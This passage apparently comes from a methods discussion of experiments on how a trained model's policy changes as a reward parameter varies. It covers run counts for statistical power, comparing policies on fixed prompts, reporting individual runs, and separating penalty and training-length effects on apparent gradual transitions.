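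Repeated runs at the same x would measure the ordinary variation between runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points on a benchmark, about 16 runs per reward are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That many runs would be very expensive for a model with 72 billion parameters, so such experiments are more practical on small models.

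The experiment should compare the policies themselves on a fixed set of prompts, since two very different policies can have the same benchmark score. It should also report every run, because averages can hide jumps. Near a tie, each run might settle on one of two behaviours, and the share that settles on the second might rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases. The average policy would then change gradually even though no single run ended up in between.

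Finally, the experimenter would repeat everything with longer training and a weaker penalty, because both a penalty and limited training can spread a jump in the exact optimum over a range of rewards. With enough training, the width of that range should shrink in proportion to the penalty weight. Without a penalty, it should shrink in inverse proportion to training time, according to Rad and colleagues' equation. If the width instead levels off above zero as training lengthens and the penalty approaches zero, the gradual response comes from the problem itself.
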